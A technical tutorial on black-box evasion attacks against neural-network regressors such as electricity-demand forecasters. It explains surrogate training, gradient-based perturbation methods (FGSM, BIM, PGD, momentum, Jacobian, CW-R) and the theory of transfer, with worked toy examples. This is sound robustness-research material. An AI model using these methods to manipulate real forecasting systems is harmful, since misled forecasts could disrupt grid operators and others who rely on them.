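# Black-box evasion attacks on neural-network regressors using surrogate models

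## The attack and what the attacker is assumed to know

A neural-network regressor is a model that takes a list of inputs and returns a number or a series of numbers, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the value of a house, or how drowsy a driver is. An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the inputs of a trained model that makes its output wrong. The attack is simplest for someone who can read the model's parameters and use them to calculate which input changes move the output most. Outsiders usually cannot read the parameters, but they can train their own model, called the surrogate model, on past inputs and outcomes. They can then find a small input change that misleads the surrogate and apply the same change to the inputs of the real model, called the target model. The method depends on transfer, which is the effect that a change computed on the surrogate has on the target.

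Evasion attacks predate deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST (2025), dates the earliest instances to 1988 and describes attacks from 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. (A classifier picks a class, such as "spam", whereas a regressor returns a number.) In 2013 Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently used gradients to compute misleading inputs. Szegedy's group, which worked on image classifiers, also noticed that images altered to fool one network often fooled another with a different architecture and different training data. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) credits this finding with leading to black-box attacks. Attacks on regressors came later. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda,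 Behboodi and Mathar (2018) computed attacks on networks that colour or reconstruct images, to which they had full access. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) estimated drowsiness and reaction time from brain-wave recordings (EEG) and found that perturbations made on a linear model also worked on a neural network, and vice versa. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) attacked electricity-demand forecasters using surrogates trained on historical data.

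### A small regressor and its errors

Take an invented network that forecasts tomorrow's peak demand for a small region, in megawatts (MW). Its inputs are tomorrow's forecast morning temperature m and afternoon temperature a, both in °C, and today's peak demand d. It has two hidden units:

```
h1 = max(0, 0.25m + 0.75a − 20)
h2 = max(0, 15 − 0.5m − 0.5a)
forecast = 450 + 0.5d + 16·h1 + 10·h2
```

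The unit h1 is active in hot weather and stands for air conditioning; h2 is active in cold weather and stands for heating. For a day with m = 20, a = 28 and d = 1,000, h1 is 6 and h2 is 0, so the forecast is 450 + 500 + 96 = 1,046 MW.

The input gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. On this hot day it is (4, 12, 0.5), so one more degree in the morning adds 4 MW to predicted demand and one more in the afternoon adds 12 MW. On a winter day with m = 2 and a = 8, the heating unit takes over and the gradient becomes (−5, −5, 0.5), so a warmer forecast lowers predicted demand. Because the gradient depends on both the model and the input, an attacker has to recompute it for each day.

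Studies of regressors mostly report three error measures. Suppose four forecasts miss by +10, −10, +10 and −50 MW, and that true demand was 1,000 MW on the first three days and 500 MW on the last. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, which is 20 MW. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, which is 26.5 MW. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides the size of each miss by the true value before averaging, which gives 3.25%. The last day makes up 63% of the MAE total, 77% of the MAPE total and 89% of the sum of squares inside the RMSE. An attack that causes rare, large errors will therefore look worse in RMSE than in MAE, and one that causes errors when demand is low will look worse in MAPE. All three measures ignore the sign of the miss, so none shows whether an attacker pushed the forecasts up or down.

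### Evasion, poisoning and the meaning of "black-box"

An evasion attack changes a model's inputs and leaves the model alone. A poisoning attack instead tampers with the training data or the model, so that the model itself is wrong. In the toy forecaster, evasion changes m or a on the day, while poisoning might change the weight 16 to 10. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) makes the same distinction for regression, between modified inputs at prediction time and modified training data. The two are easy to confuse in the literature. Meng and colleagues, for example, cite work by Jagielski and colleagues on linear regression as the earlier attack on regressors, but that work was about poisoning. A surrogate attack also uses historical data, but the attacker only reads the records.

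A white-box attacker knows the target's parameters and can compute its gradient, while a black-box attacker has access to neither. Researchers run white-box attacks even where no real attacker would have such access, because the results give a worst case for comparison. NIST uses "black-box" only for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, and calls attackers "gray-box" if they know the architecture or hold data distributed like the training data. By that standard, most surrogate attacks on regressors are gray-box. For instance, the attacker in the demand-forecasting study knows whether the target is a feed-forward or a recurrent network. Work on transfer mostly uses "black-box" more broadly, for any attacker without access to the parameters and gradients.

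### What the attacker holds

The term "black-box" covers many cases, so it helps to ask separately what information the attacker has, whether they know the target's model family, and which inputs they can change.

The attacker learns about the target from historical data, queries, or both. A query is one input sent to the target whose output the attacker sees. With historical data alone, the attacker trains a surrogate and sends the attack without querying the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) call this no-query case the most realistic in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a study of classifiers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, also allow no queries in their tests on image classifiers. NIST, however, calls attacks through a system's ordinary interface the most practical. Both views can be right because access varies by system. Anyone can query an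 online valuation service by filling in its form, but a forecaster inside a control room may be inaccessible from outside. With queries alone, the attacker can train a surrogate on the target's outputs or estimate the target's slopes directly. With both, the attacker can train a first surrogate on historical data and correct it with queries.

The model family is the broad type of model, such as a recurrent network or a linear regression. An attacker who knows it can train a surrogate of the same type. An attacker who doesn't must guess or use several types at once. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) recommends using several types to attack image classifiers when queries are impossible.

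The last assumption is about which inputs the attacker can change. Chen and colleagues let their attacker change only temperatures, because the operator takes those from outside weather services. In the toy forecaster, the same attacker could change m and a but not d. Demontis and colleagues write such limits as lower and upper bounds on each input, and set both bounds to the original value for any input the attacker cannot change. Balda and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and allow changes in only one group. These restrictions matter a great deal for regressors on tabular or time-series data, because the attacker rarely controls the whole input there, whereas someone who uploads an image does.

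| Attacker holds | Target's family known | Target's family unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data, no queries | Chen and colleagues: demand regressors, only temperatures changeable | Meng and colleagues: EEG regressors, surrogate and target of different families, all inputs changeable. Demontis and colleagues: digit classifiers, all pixels changeable within bounds |
| Queries, no historical data | Chen and colleagues: slopes estimated from queries, only temperatures changeable; the method makes no use of the family | Kurakin and colleagues: "black box with probing", a scenario for image classifiers |
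| Both | No example in these studies | No example in these studies |

### Two kinds of historical data

Historical data pair past inputs with either the actual outcomes or the predictions the target made at the time. A surrogate trained on the outcomes learns to predict them, while one trained on the target's predictions learns to imitate the target.

A surrogate trained on true outcomes learns the same task as the target. Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers this way, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the target and the surrogate, and did not use the target to label the surrogate's images. The data set in the demand-forecasting study also contains real past demand. Such a surrogate resembles the target only to the extent that both have learned the same real relationship. Suppose actual demand on hot days rises by 9 MW for each degree in the afternoon, but the toy forecaster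 has a slope of 12. A good surrogate trained on outcomes will have a slope near 9, because its data does not reflect the target's error.

A surrogate trained on the target's past predictions copies the target, including its mistakes, and its slope will come out near 12. The predictions are also cleaner data than real demand, which varies for reasons the inputs don't capture, whereas a fixed network always returns the same number for the same inputs. Past predictions are still less useful than queries, because the attacker can't choose the inputs. Kurakin and colleagues point out, for classifiers, that an attacker who can query the target can choose inputs that show exactly where its answer changes.

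Either kind of record may not match the inputs the target received. Chen and colleagues note that their forecasting models train on recorded weather but run on weather forecasts. So an attacker who pairs the target's old predictions with recorded temperatures trains the copy on slightly wrong inputs.

### How large a change is allowed

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value. The L2, or Euclidean, norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

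Suppose the attacker can change only the two temperatures on the hot day and wants to raise the forecast. Under an L-infinity budget of 1°C, the best move is to raise both by 1°C, which adds 4 + 12 = 16 MW. Under an L2 budget of 1°C, the best changes are proportional to the slopes, 0.32°C in the morning and 0.95°C in the afternoon, and add 12.6 MW. Raising both temperatures by 1°C is a change with an L2 length of 1.41°C. With an L2 budget of that size, the attacker can add 17.9 MW instead of 16 by raising the morning temperature 0.45°C and the afternoon temperature 1.34°C.

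The gap widens with more inputs. Changing each of 24 hourly temperatures by one degree is still a perturbation of size 1 in L-infinity, but 4.9 in L2. Two studies with "ε = 1" may therefore describe very different attackers. Budgets are also hard to compare across units. Awad and colleagues use ε = 16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, which has no counterpart in degrees. Where inputs have different units, as temperature and demand do, researchers usually rescale them before applying a single budget. The norm should match the checks the attacker must get past, such as L-infinity for a filter that inspects each reading alone, or L2 for a limit on the sum of squared deviations.

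### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the class changes. Regression has "no natural margin", as Balda and colleagues put it, because almost any input change moves the output a little. In the toy forecast, even a 0.1°C change in the afternoon temperature shifts the output by 1.2 MW. Someone therefore has to decide how large a shift counts as a successful attack.

An attacker may want to maximise the model's error, which means finding the perturbation within the budget that moves the prediction furthest from the true outcome, in either direction. The attacker often does not know that outcome, and in forecasting nobody knows it yet, so Balda and colleagues use the model's prediction on the unperturbed input instead. The squared distance from that prediction has zero slope at the unperturbed input, which gives a gradient method no direction to follow, so they start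 from a random point nearby. The substitution also means the attacker cannot tell which direction increases the true error. Adding 16 MW to the toy forecast and subtracting 16 MW score equally well, but if demand turns out to be 1,060 MW, adding 16 MW cuts the error from 14 MW to 2 MW.

A directional attack avoids this, because the attacker aims only to push the prediction as far as possible up or down. The attacker in the demand-forecasting study does this, as does the seller in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025), who gives false details of a property to get a higher valuation and has no interest in its true value. The natural measure of such an attack is the shift in the chosen direction, which added error can understate.

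Other studies count an attack as successful only if it shifts the output by a minimum amount. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires a deviation of at least θ from the original output, in any direction. Meng and colleagues require an upward shift of at least t. They first define this shift relative to the true outcome but count successes relative to the model's original prediction, which is stricter when the model already predicts too high. With t = 0.2 and white-box access, 99.94% of their attacks on one drowsiness network succeeded. The mean output rose from 0.37 to 0.57, while RMSE rose about half as much, from 0.136 to 0.237. Random noise with more than three times the L2 norm never succeeded. This baseline is useful in any such study because it separates the effect of a targeted perturbation from general sensitivity to bad data.

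The choice of threshold can determine whether an attack counts as successful. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), an attack on models that rate the emotion in music stops once either the mean squared error or the correlation with the true ratings reaches a preset limit. Adding the same amount to every predicted rating would leave the correlation unchanged, however large the error became. The threshold that matters to a model's user is usually the one at which they would act differently. If the toy region's operator starts a reserve generator when the forecast passes 1,060 MW, the 16 MW attack starts the generator but the 12.6 MW attack does not.

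### The transfer ratio

Unlike these measures, the transfer ratio distinguishes a poor surrogate from a target whose predictions are hard to change. It is the extra error that a perturbation made with the surrogate causes on the target, divided by the extra error from a white-box perturbation with the same budget.

Suppose true demand on the hot day is 1,040 MW, so the unattacked forecast of 1,046 MW is 6 MW too high. With an L2 budget of 1°C, the upward white-box attack adds 12.6 MW to the error, bringing it to 18.6 MW. Suppose also that the surrogate gives the morning temperature too much weight, with slopes of 12 MW per °C for the morning and 5 for the afternoon. Its best perturbation is 0.92°C in the morning and 0.38°C in the afternoon. Applied to the target, this adds 8.3 MW, so the transfer ratio is 8.3 / 12.6, or 0.66. Under an L-infinity budget of 1°C, the attack computed from the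 same surrogate would raise both temperatures by 1°C, as the white-box attack does, and the ratio would be 1.

When the true outcome lies between the original and attacked forecasts, the extra error is smaller than the shift in the forecast. This changes the transfer ratio, so it is safer to average the extra errors over many inputs before dividing. The ratio can exceed 1 on a real network because a white-box search may not find the best perturbation. A ratio near 1 on a very stable target may reflect only trivial damage, so the extra error should be reported alongside it. Demontis and colleagues make the corresponding comparison for classifiers, using the increases in loss from surrogate and white-box attacks. Most work on classifiers instead counts fooled inputs. Kurakin and colleagues report that between a few percent and almost 100% of misleading images transfer, depending on the models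 and the data. Such a count cannot give a transfer ratio for a regressor because it shows only whether the class changed.

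## How past records become a surrogate and a perturbation

Chen and colleagues use the term "learn and attack" for a surrogate attack that makes no queries to the target. The attacker trains and checks the surrogate on past records, then uses it to compute the perturbation. They interact with the target only in the last step, so they get no warning if an earlier step has gone wrong.

### Records, training and the held-out check

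The records must cover the inputs the target uses. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's data have the same features as the target's training data. In their experiments, they trained the surrogate on the target's own training set, and they note that a smaller or different set could weaken the attack. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, a study of attacks on household power forecasts, object that access to the full history is often unrealistic. Operators tend to keep it in secure systems, and an attacker who has to act while forecasts are coming out sees only a recent window. But their own attacker has white-box access, so their results don't show how good a surrogate trained on a short window would be. Access also varies by field. Chen and colleagues, for example, downloaded national demand data from a public service.

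A missing input can distort the surrogate's slopes. Suppose that demand rises by 9 MW per degree and also rises with humidity, and that hot days are usually humid. A surrogate trained without humidity will attribute some of humidity's effect to temperature and might learn a slope of 12 MW per degree. It will still forecast well on ordinary days. But if the attacker raises the temperature and leaves the humidity alone, a target that uses both inputs will respond less than the surrogate does.

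Training then works as it does for any regressor. With the loss that Chen and colleagues use, the attacker solves

```
choose θ to minimise  (1/T) · Σ |g(x_t; θ) − y_t|
```

where g is the surrogate, θ its parameters, T the number of records, and x_t and y_t the inputs and outcome in record t. Training varies θ and keeps the inputs fixed. The later attack keeps θ fixed and varies the inputs. The surrogate can also go out of date. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, point out that operators of traffic forecasters often update them, sometimes every hour.

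The attacker checks the surrogate by measuring its error on held-out records. For time series, these should be the latest records, because neighbouring hours resemble each other and a random split would make the test too easy. Liu and colleagues train on the first 70% of their data, tune on the next 10% and test on the last 20%.

A low held-out error is weak evidence that an attack will transfer. Suppose that on every past day the afternoon was exactly 8°C warmer than the morning. A model with slopes of 4 MW per degree for the morning and 12 for the afternoon then makes the same predictions on those days as one with slopes of 12 and 4, once the constants are adjusted. But the two models lead to different perturbations under an L2 budget. Learn and attack assumes that the surrogate also behaves like the target on perturbed inputs, which the held-out records don't contain. An attacker can learn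 a little more by training several surrogates and testing whether a perturbation made on one also changes the predictions of the others, although this won't reveal mistakes they all share.

### Four ways to compute the perturbation

Most attacks on regressors use rules that researchers first developed for image classifiers. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, write out four of them for forecasting. In slightly simplified notation, for an L-infinity budget, they are:

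```
FGSM      δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

BIM       δ(0) = 0
          δ(k+1) = clip( δ(k) + α · sign(∇L(x + δ(k))) )

PGD       as BIM, but each entry of δ(0) is drawn at random
          between −ε and ε

Momentum  δ(0) = 0,  v(0) = 0
          v(k+1) = μ · v(k) + ∇L(x + δ(k)) / ‖∇L(x + δ(k))‖₁
          δ(k+1) = clip( δ(k) + α · sign(v(k+1)) )
```

The original input is x and the perturbation is δ. L, computed on the surrogate, is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the inputs. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, 0 or −1. The budget is ε, the step size is α, and k counts the steps. The clip function resets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. In the momentum rule, v is a running total of past gradients, μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of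 the entries.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step to the edge of the budget. If the surrogate were linear, this step would be optimal under an L-infinity budget. On a curved surrogate, the slopes change along the way, so a full-sized step may overshoot.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps than FGSM and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) compared the two methods on networks that forecast household power use, with white-box access and an ε of 0.2 for both. FGSM raised the RMSE of a convolutional network by 19.9%, and BIM raised it by 25.9%. For an LSTM recurrent network, the increases were 12.3% and 22.9%. The paper's printed BIM algorithm adds each step to the original input instead of the current one. Followed literally, it could never move an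 input by more than α, which was set to 0.001.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start to BIM. Different starts can lead to different perturbations, so the attacker can run the search several times and keep the best result.

The momentum variant is meant to improve transfer. A surrogate has small bends that the target lacks, and a step that follows one of them doesn't help against the target. Adding up gradients from successive points keeps the slopes that persist and weakens those that appear at only one point. Su and colleagues print this rule with the old total v(k) in the last line. The version above updates v first because v(0) is zero, so the first step would otherwise do nothing.

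The attacker can also average the gradients of several surrogates before taking the sign. If three surrogates have slopes of −10, −8 and +6 for an input, the average is −4, so the step follows the two negative slopes. This helps if the surrogates make different mistakes. If they were all trained on the same records with the same humidity column missing, averaging leaves their shared mistake in place.

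### Keeping the change within the budget

The clip in these rules is a projection, which moves a perturbation that is too large to the nearest allowed one. Under an L2 budget, projection shrinks the whole perturbation. If δ has length 2 and ε is 1, the attacker halves every entry. In their white-box and surrogate attacks, Chen and colleagues instead add a penalty that grows without limit as the perturbation approaches the edge of the budget. Their steps have a fixed size, so a step could jump past the edge, where the penalty is undefined. The attacker would therefore still have to check the perturbation's final size.

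A perturbation can stay within the budget and still be implausible, for example if it makes the day's minimum temperature higher than its maximum. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes a variant of BIM that multiplies the gradient by a matrix of zeros and ones at each step to preserve relations between inputs. The attacker has to know those relations, and a data check that the attacker doesn't know about may still catch the change.

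### Three steps of BIM on a toy surrogate

Suppose an attacker has trained a small surrogate for the toy demand forecaster. Today's demand is fixed at 1,000 MW, so only the morning temperature m and the afternoon temperature a can vary:

```
h1 = max(0, a − 20)
h2 = max(0, 16 − 0.5m − 0.5a)
g  = 950 + 16·h1 + 20·h2
```

The attacker wants to lower the forecast on a day with m = 9 and a = 19.5, so L is −g. The budget ε is 1.5°C and the step size α is 0.6°C. To lower g, each step raises inputs with negative slopes and lowers those with positive slopes.

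| | m (°C) | a (°C) | g (MW) | Gradient of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.0 | 19.5 | 985.0 | (−10, −10) |
| After step 1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 974.6 | (−10, +6) |
| After step 2 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 973.0 | (−10, −10) |
| After step 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 965.6 | (−10, +6) |

The first step raises both temperatures, taking the afternoon temperature a above 20°C. There the air-conditioning unit h1 switches on and the afternoon slope turns positive, so the second step lowers a. The third step would raise m to 10.8, but clipping limits it to 10.5. In total, the forecast falls by 19.4 MW. FGSM would have moved to m = 10.5 and a = 21 in one step, lowering the forecast by only 14 MW. The best possible perturbation has a = 20 and lowers it by 20 MW.

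With momentum and μ = 1, the afternoon temperature keeps rising in the second step because the total from the first step outweighs the new slope. It falls back in the third step, and the run ends at the same point. If the surrogate had only a slight bend at 20°C, the momentum run would have continued past that temperature.

### What the attacker tries to increase

Classifier attacks usually increase cross-entropy, a loss defined on class probabilities, so a regression attack needs a different L. Su and colleagues describe three options from the forecasting literature. For a forecast of H values, with ŷ_h the prediction and y_h the true outcome at step h, they are:

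```
squared error       L = (1/H) · Σ (ŷ_h − y_h)²
absolute error      L = (1/H) · Σ |ŷ_h − y_h|
signed prediction   L = λ · ŷ_h,   with λ = +1 (up) or −1 (down)
```

The first two give error-maximising attacks and the third gives a directional one. For a single output, squared and absolute error lead to the same FGSM perturbation, because their gradients differ only in length and the sign function discards length. For a series, the perturbations can differ, because squared error gives most weight to the hours where the forecast is already furthest off, while absolute error weights all hours equally. Chen and colleagues use the signed prediction, but their formula has the opposite sign because they minimise, so γ = 1 lowers the forecast and γ = −1 raises it.

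An attacker can also aim for a specific result. *FABLE* (2025) adapts FGSM to weather forecasting by choosing a false forecast and reducing the distance between it and the model's output. Meng and colleagues seek an increase of at least t by minimising the loss max(g(x) + t − g(x′), 0), where x′ is the perturbed input. Once the output has risen by t, the gradient becomes zero and the search stops.

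### The reference-value problem

Squared error requires a reference value y. Its gradient for a single output is

```
∇L = 2 · (g(x) − y) · ∇g(x)
```

If the surrogate's own prediction g(x) replaced y, the bracket would be zero, and BIM would stay at its starting point in the toy run.

In the formula, ∇g gives the slopes, and y determines only whether the attack follows them up or down. If true demand turns out to be 990 MW, the toy forecast of 985 MW is too low and the attack pushes it lower, whereas if true demand is 980 MW, the attack pushes the forecast higher. An attacker who knows y therefore knows in advance whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

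Many forecasting papers, including those of Su and colleagues and of Mode and Hoque, define the attack with the true outcome, which a real attacker can't know in advance. Mode and Hoque use one symbol for both the correct label and the model's output, but their attacks raised the error, so they must have used a value that differed from the model's output.

How much it helps an attacker to know the true outcome depends on the size of the attack. Suppose a forecast misses by e and the perturbation can shift it by s in either direction. An attacker who knows the outcome always raises the error to e + s. One who picks the direction at random gets e + s half the time and |e − s| the other half. If s is smaller than e, the average error is still e, so the attack adds nothing to the MAE. If s is larger, the average is s, so the attack adds s − e. Tests that use the true outcome therefore overstate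 the threat most, proportionally, when the perturbation budget is small.

The simplest solution is to choose whether to raise or lower the prediction and use the signed prediction as the objective. This objective requires no reference value, and its gradient is zero only where the surrogate is flat. For an hourly series, the attacker must also choose which hours to push.

Balda and colleagues use a random start, which also restores the gradient, but the search then continues in whichever direction the start moved the output. In the toy model, a budget of 1.5°C can raise the forecast by 30 MW or lower it by 20 MW, so a single start may find the weaker direction. Liu and colleagues get a similar effect by adding small random noise to the model's forecast and using the result in place of the true outcome. The noise then sets the initial direction for each output.

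Liu and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the true outcome matters little when the attack is strong. When they changed traffic speeds at 10% of sensors by up to half the speed range, the MAE rose from 1.98 to 6.13 with stand-in outcomes and from 2.03 to 6.47 with true outcomes. However, the attacker with true outcomes also had the latest sensor readings, which the other attacker had to estimate, and the researchers retrained the model between the two attacks.

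A third possibility is to predict the direction. Su and colleagues describe a method by Jiao and colleagues that trains one classifier to decide which inputs to attack and another to choose between up and down. If s is smaller than e and the second classifier is right 60% of the time, the attack adds on average 0.6s − 0.4s = 0.2s, a fifth of what it would add if the attacker knew the true outcome. A classifier that did much better would have found a systematic bias in the forecasts, which the operator could also find and correct.

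All of these are legitimate in a robustness test, but they describe different attackers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* finds that evaluation strategies for regression are still lacking, so a test report should state whether the attack used the true outcome, who or what chose the direction, and how many random starts it took. A test with true outcomes gives a useful worst case, as long as nobody presents it as what an attacker could do to a live forecast.

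### The Jacobian attack and the smallest perturbation

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, avoid the zero gradient by working with the slopes directly. Their attack is white-box, so someone without access to the target would run it on a surrogate. It uses the Jacobian, a table with one row of input slopes for each output. Near x, the network's output changes by roughly the Jacobian times the perturbation, so the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that makes this product largest. (The paper prints "minimize" at this step, but the goal is to maximise.)

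For common norms the answer is a formula, with no need for repeated steps. With a single output the Jacobian is just the gradient of g, and if all inputs are on the same scale, the solutions are:

```
L2 budget δ            e = δ · ∇g / ‖∇g‖₂
L-infinity budget δ    e = δ · sign(∇g)
L1 budget δ            all of δ on the input with the steepest slope
```

In these formulas, e is the perturbation and δ is its maximum size. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L-infinity solution is the same as FGSM with the signed prediction. When inputs are on different scales, the method can measure each change in standard deviations of that input.

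The formulas don't determine the sign of the perturbation, because e and −e shift a linear model's output by the same amount in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues therefore run the network with both and keep the one whose output is further from the true outcome, or from the model's original output if the true outcome is unavailable. In the toy model, the original output is 985 MW. Raising both temperatures by 1.5°C gives 971 MW and lowering both gives 1,015 MW, so the attacker would lower them if the true outcome were unavailable, but raise them if it were 1,010 MW.

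Their results show the advantage of knowing the outcome. On a network that predicts a power plant's output, the original MAE was 0.0064 on the scaled data. The smaller of two attacks shifted predictions by 0.0040 on average and raised the MAE by 0.0039, so almost the whole shift became extra error. If every original error had been 0.0064 and every shift 0.0040, choosing between e and −e with equal probability would have left the MAE unchanged on average.

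Their method also removes any inputs the attacker can't change before it solves for the attack. Computing a full attack and then deleting the forbidden changes wastes part of the budget. For example, the toy target has slopes of 4, 12 and 0.5 on a hot day. Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of 1 and controls only the morning temperature. The full attack changes that temperature by 0.32°C, which adds 1.3 MW after the other changes are deleted. Solving for the morning temperature alone changes it by 1°C and adds 4 MW.

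The attacks so far fix the budget and look for the largest effect. The Carlini-Wagner attack, originally for classifiers, fixes the effect and looks for the smallest perturbation. Meng and colleagues' regression version, CW-R, solves

```
minimise over ω:  ‖x′ − x‖₂ + c · max( g(x) + t − g(x′), 0 )
with              x′ = ½ · (tanh(ω) + 1)
```

The first term is the size of the perturbation, and the second is how much of the shift t is still missing. The tanh function keeps every input between 0 and 1, the range of the scaled data, so the search can vary ω freely. The weight c balances the two terms. The algorithm tries a larger c if the attack falls short of t and a smaller c if the attack succeeds.

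On one of the white-box drowsiness networks, CW-R needed an average L2 change of 0.59 to raise the output by 0.2, while an iterated sign attack needed 1.73 but much less computation. The sign attack overshot and raised the mean output by 0.245, while CW-R stopped almost exactly at 0.2. That precision is a drawback when the attack is computed on a surrogate, because the attack misses its threshold if the target model responds even slightly less. An attacker would have to set t higher than the shift they need, and they can't tell how much higher without querying the target model.

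### Applying the perturbation to the target

The attacker now adds the perturbation to the target's real input, which they must be able to read and change before the target uses it. If the latest readings arrive too late, the attacker has to compute the perturbation from an estimate of the input. Liu and colleagues estimate the current traffic from earlier readings, compute the perturbation for that estimate, and add it to the real data. The slopes are then calculated for traffic conditions that may differ slightly from the real ones.

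The attacker has to convert the perturbation from the surrogate's scaled inputs back to the original units, because the target may scale its inputs differently. For example, if the surrogate scales temperature records spanning 40°C to a range of 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 means 2°C.

Attacks on forecasting models face a restriction that image attacks don't. If a model uses the past 24 hourly readings, each reading is an input to 24 successive forecasts. If the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each forecast, the same reading may need to rise for one and fall for the next. Su and colleagues point out that nobody can carry out such an attack by altering the data, since a past reading can have only one value. Their method combines the gradients from all the forecasts that share a reading and computes a single change for it. A test that perturbs the inputs to each forecast separately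 gives the attacker more freedom than this method does.

Finally, the target may respond less than the surrogate. On the day of the toy run, the BIM perturbation lowers the surrogate's forecast by 19.4 MW, but it lowers the forecast of the target from the earlier example by only 7.5 MW, from 957.5 to 950. The attacker with the surrogate sees only the 19.4 MW fall. The target's heating unit switches off once the two temperatures add up to 30°C, and further warming has no effect until its air-conditioning unit switches on. Even a white-box attacker could not have lowered the forecast further, because 950 MW is the lowest the target can predict when today's demand is 1,000 MW.

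## Why a perturbation made on one regressor moves another

The target's slopes limit how much a perturbation made on the surrogate can change the target's prediction. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an early explanation of transfer by Ian Goodfellow's group, which worked on image classifiers. The explanation is that common networks behave almost linearly and different models learn similar functions, so a perturbation that points in the right direction for one model tends to work on others. A short derivation makes this precise for small perturbations.

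### The first-order result

Let f be the target, g the surrogate, and ∇f and ∇g their input gradients at the original input x. A small perturbation δ changes the target's prediction by roughly

```
f(x + δ) − f(x)  ≈  ∇f · δ
```

where the dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its input and adding up the results. To raise the prediction under an L2 budget of ε, the attacker spends the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient, so δ = ε · ∇g / ‖∇g‖₂. Substituting this gives

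```
shift of the target  ≈  ε · ‖∇f‖₂ · cos(∇f, ∇g)
```

The last factor is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A white-box attack has an alignment of 1, so the alignment is the fraction of the white-box shift that the surrogate attack achieves. In the earlier example, the target had slopes of 4 and 12 and the surrogate had slopes of 12 and 5. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.66, the same as the transfer ratio. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate whose slopes are all twice the target's transfers perfectly.

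Demontis and colleagues derived this result for classifiers. Their attacker maximises −y · f(x), where y is a label of −1 or +1 and f(x) is the raw score that the classifier turns into a class. This pushes the score up or down, so the derivation also holds for directional attacks on regressors. In their experiments, however, they counted misclassifications.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker changes every input by ε in the direction of the surrogate's slope. The target then moves by

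```
shift of the target  ≈  ε · Σ aᵢ · |slope of f for input i|

aᵢ = +1 if the two models' slopes for input i have the same sign,
     −1 if they have opposite signs
```

Under an L-infinity budget, only the signs of the surrogate's slopes matter, not their sizes. Take a linear target with weights (3, 1, −2), a surrogate with weights (2.5, 1.5, −1) and a budget of 0.1. All three surrogate weights are wrong, but their signs match the target's, so the attack raises the target's output by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, as much as a white-box attack would. If the surrogate's second weight is −0.5 instead, the attacker lowers the second input, and the target's output rises by only 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4.

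| Attack computed on | Perturbation, L-infinity budget 0.1 | Target's shift | Gradient alignment | Target's shift, L2 budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself (3, 1, −2) | (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Surrogate (2.5, 1.5, −1) | (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Surrogate (2.5, −0.5, −1) | (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The wrong sign reduces the effect by a third under L-infinity but by only 12% under L2, because an L2 attacker makes a small change to any input with a small surrogate slope. If the surrogate had got the sign of the first weight wrong, the L-infinity attack would not have moved the target at all. To predict how well an L-infinity attack will transfer, a tester should therefore compare the signs of the two models' slopes, weighted by the size of the target's slopes, instead of computing the cosine.

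### Larger perturbations

The first-order result ignores changes in the target's gradient along the perturbation. If the gradient changes with distance at a rate of at most β, the true shift under an L2 budget of ε lies within βε²/2 of the first-order value. Suppose the gradient has length 10, the alignment is 0.6 and β is 4. With ε = 1, the shift is 6 give or take 2, so the attack certainly works. With ε = 3, it is 18 give or take 18, so the formula no longer guarantees any shift. An L-infinity perturbation of d inputs can have an L2 length of ε√d, which makes the possible deviation d times as large.

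The toy forecasters have corners where the gradient jumps, so no finite β exists there. In the earlier BIM run, a first-order estimate from the target's slopes of −5 and −5 gives a fall of 10.5 MW, but the actual fall was 7.5 MW.

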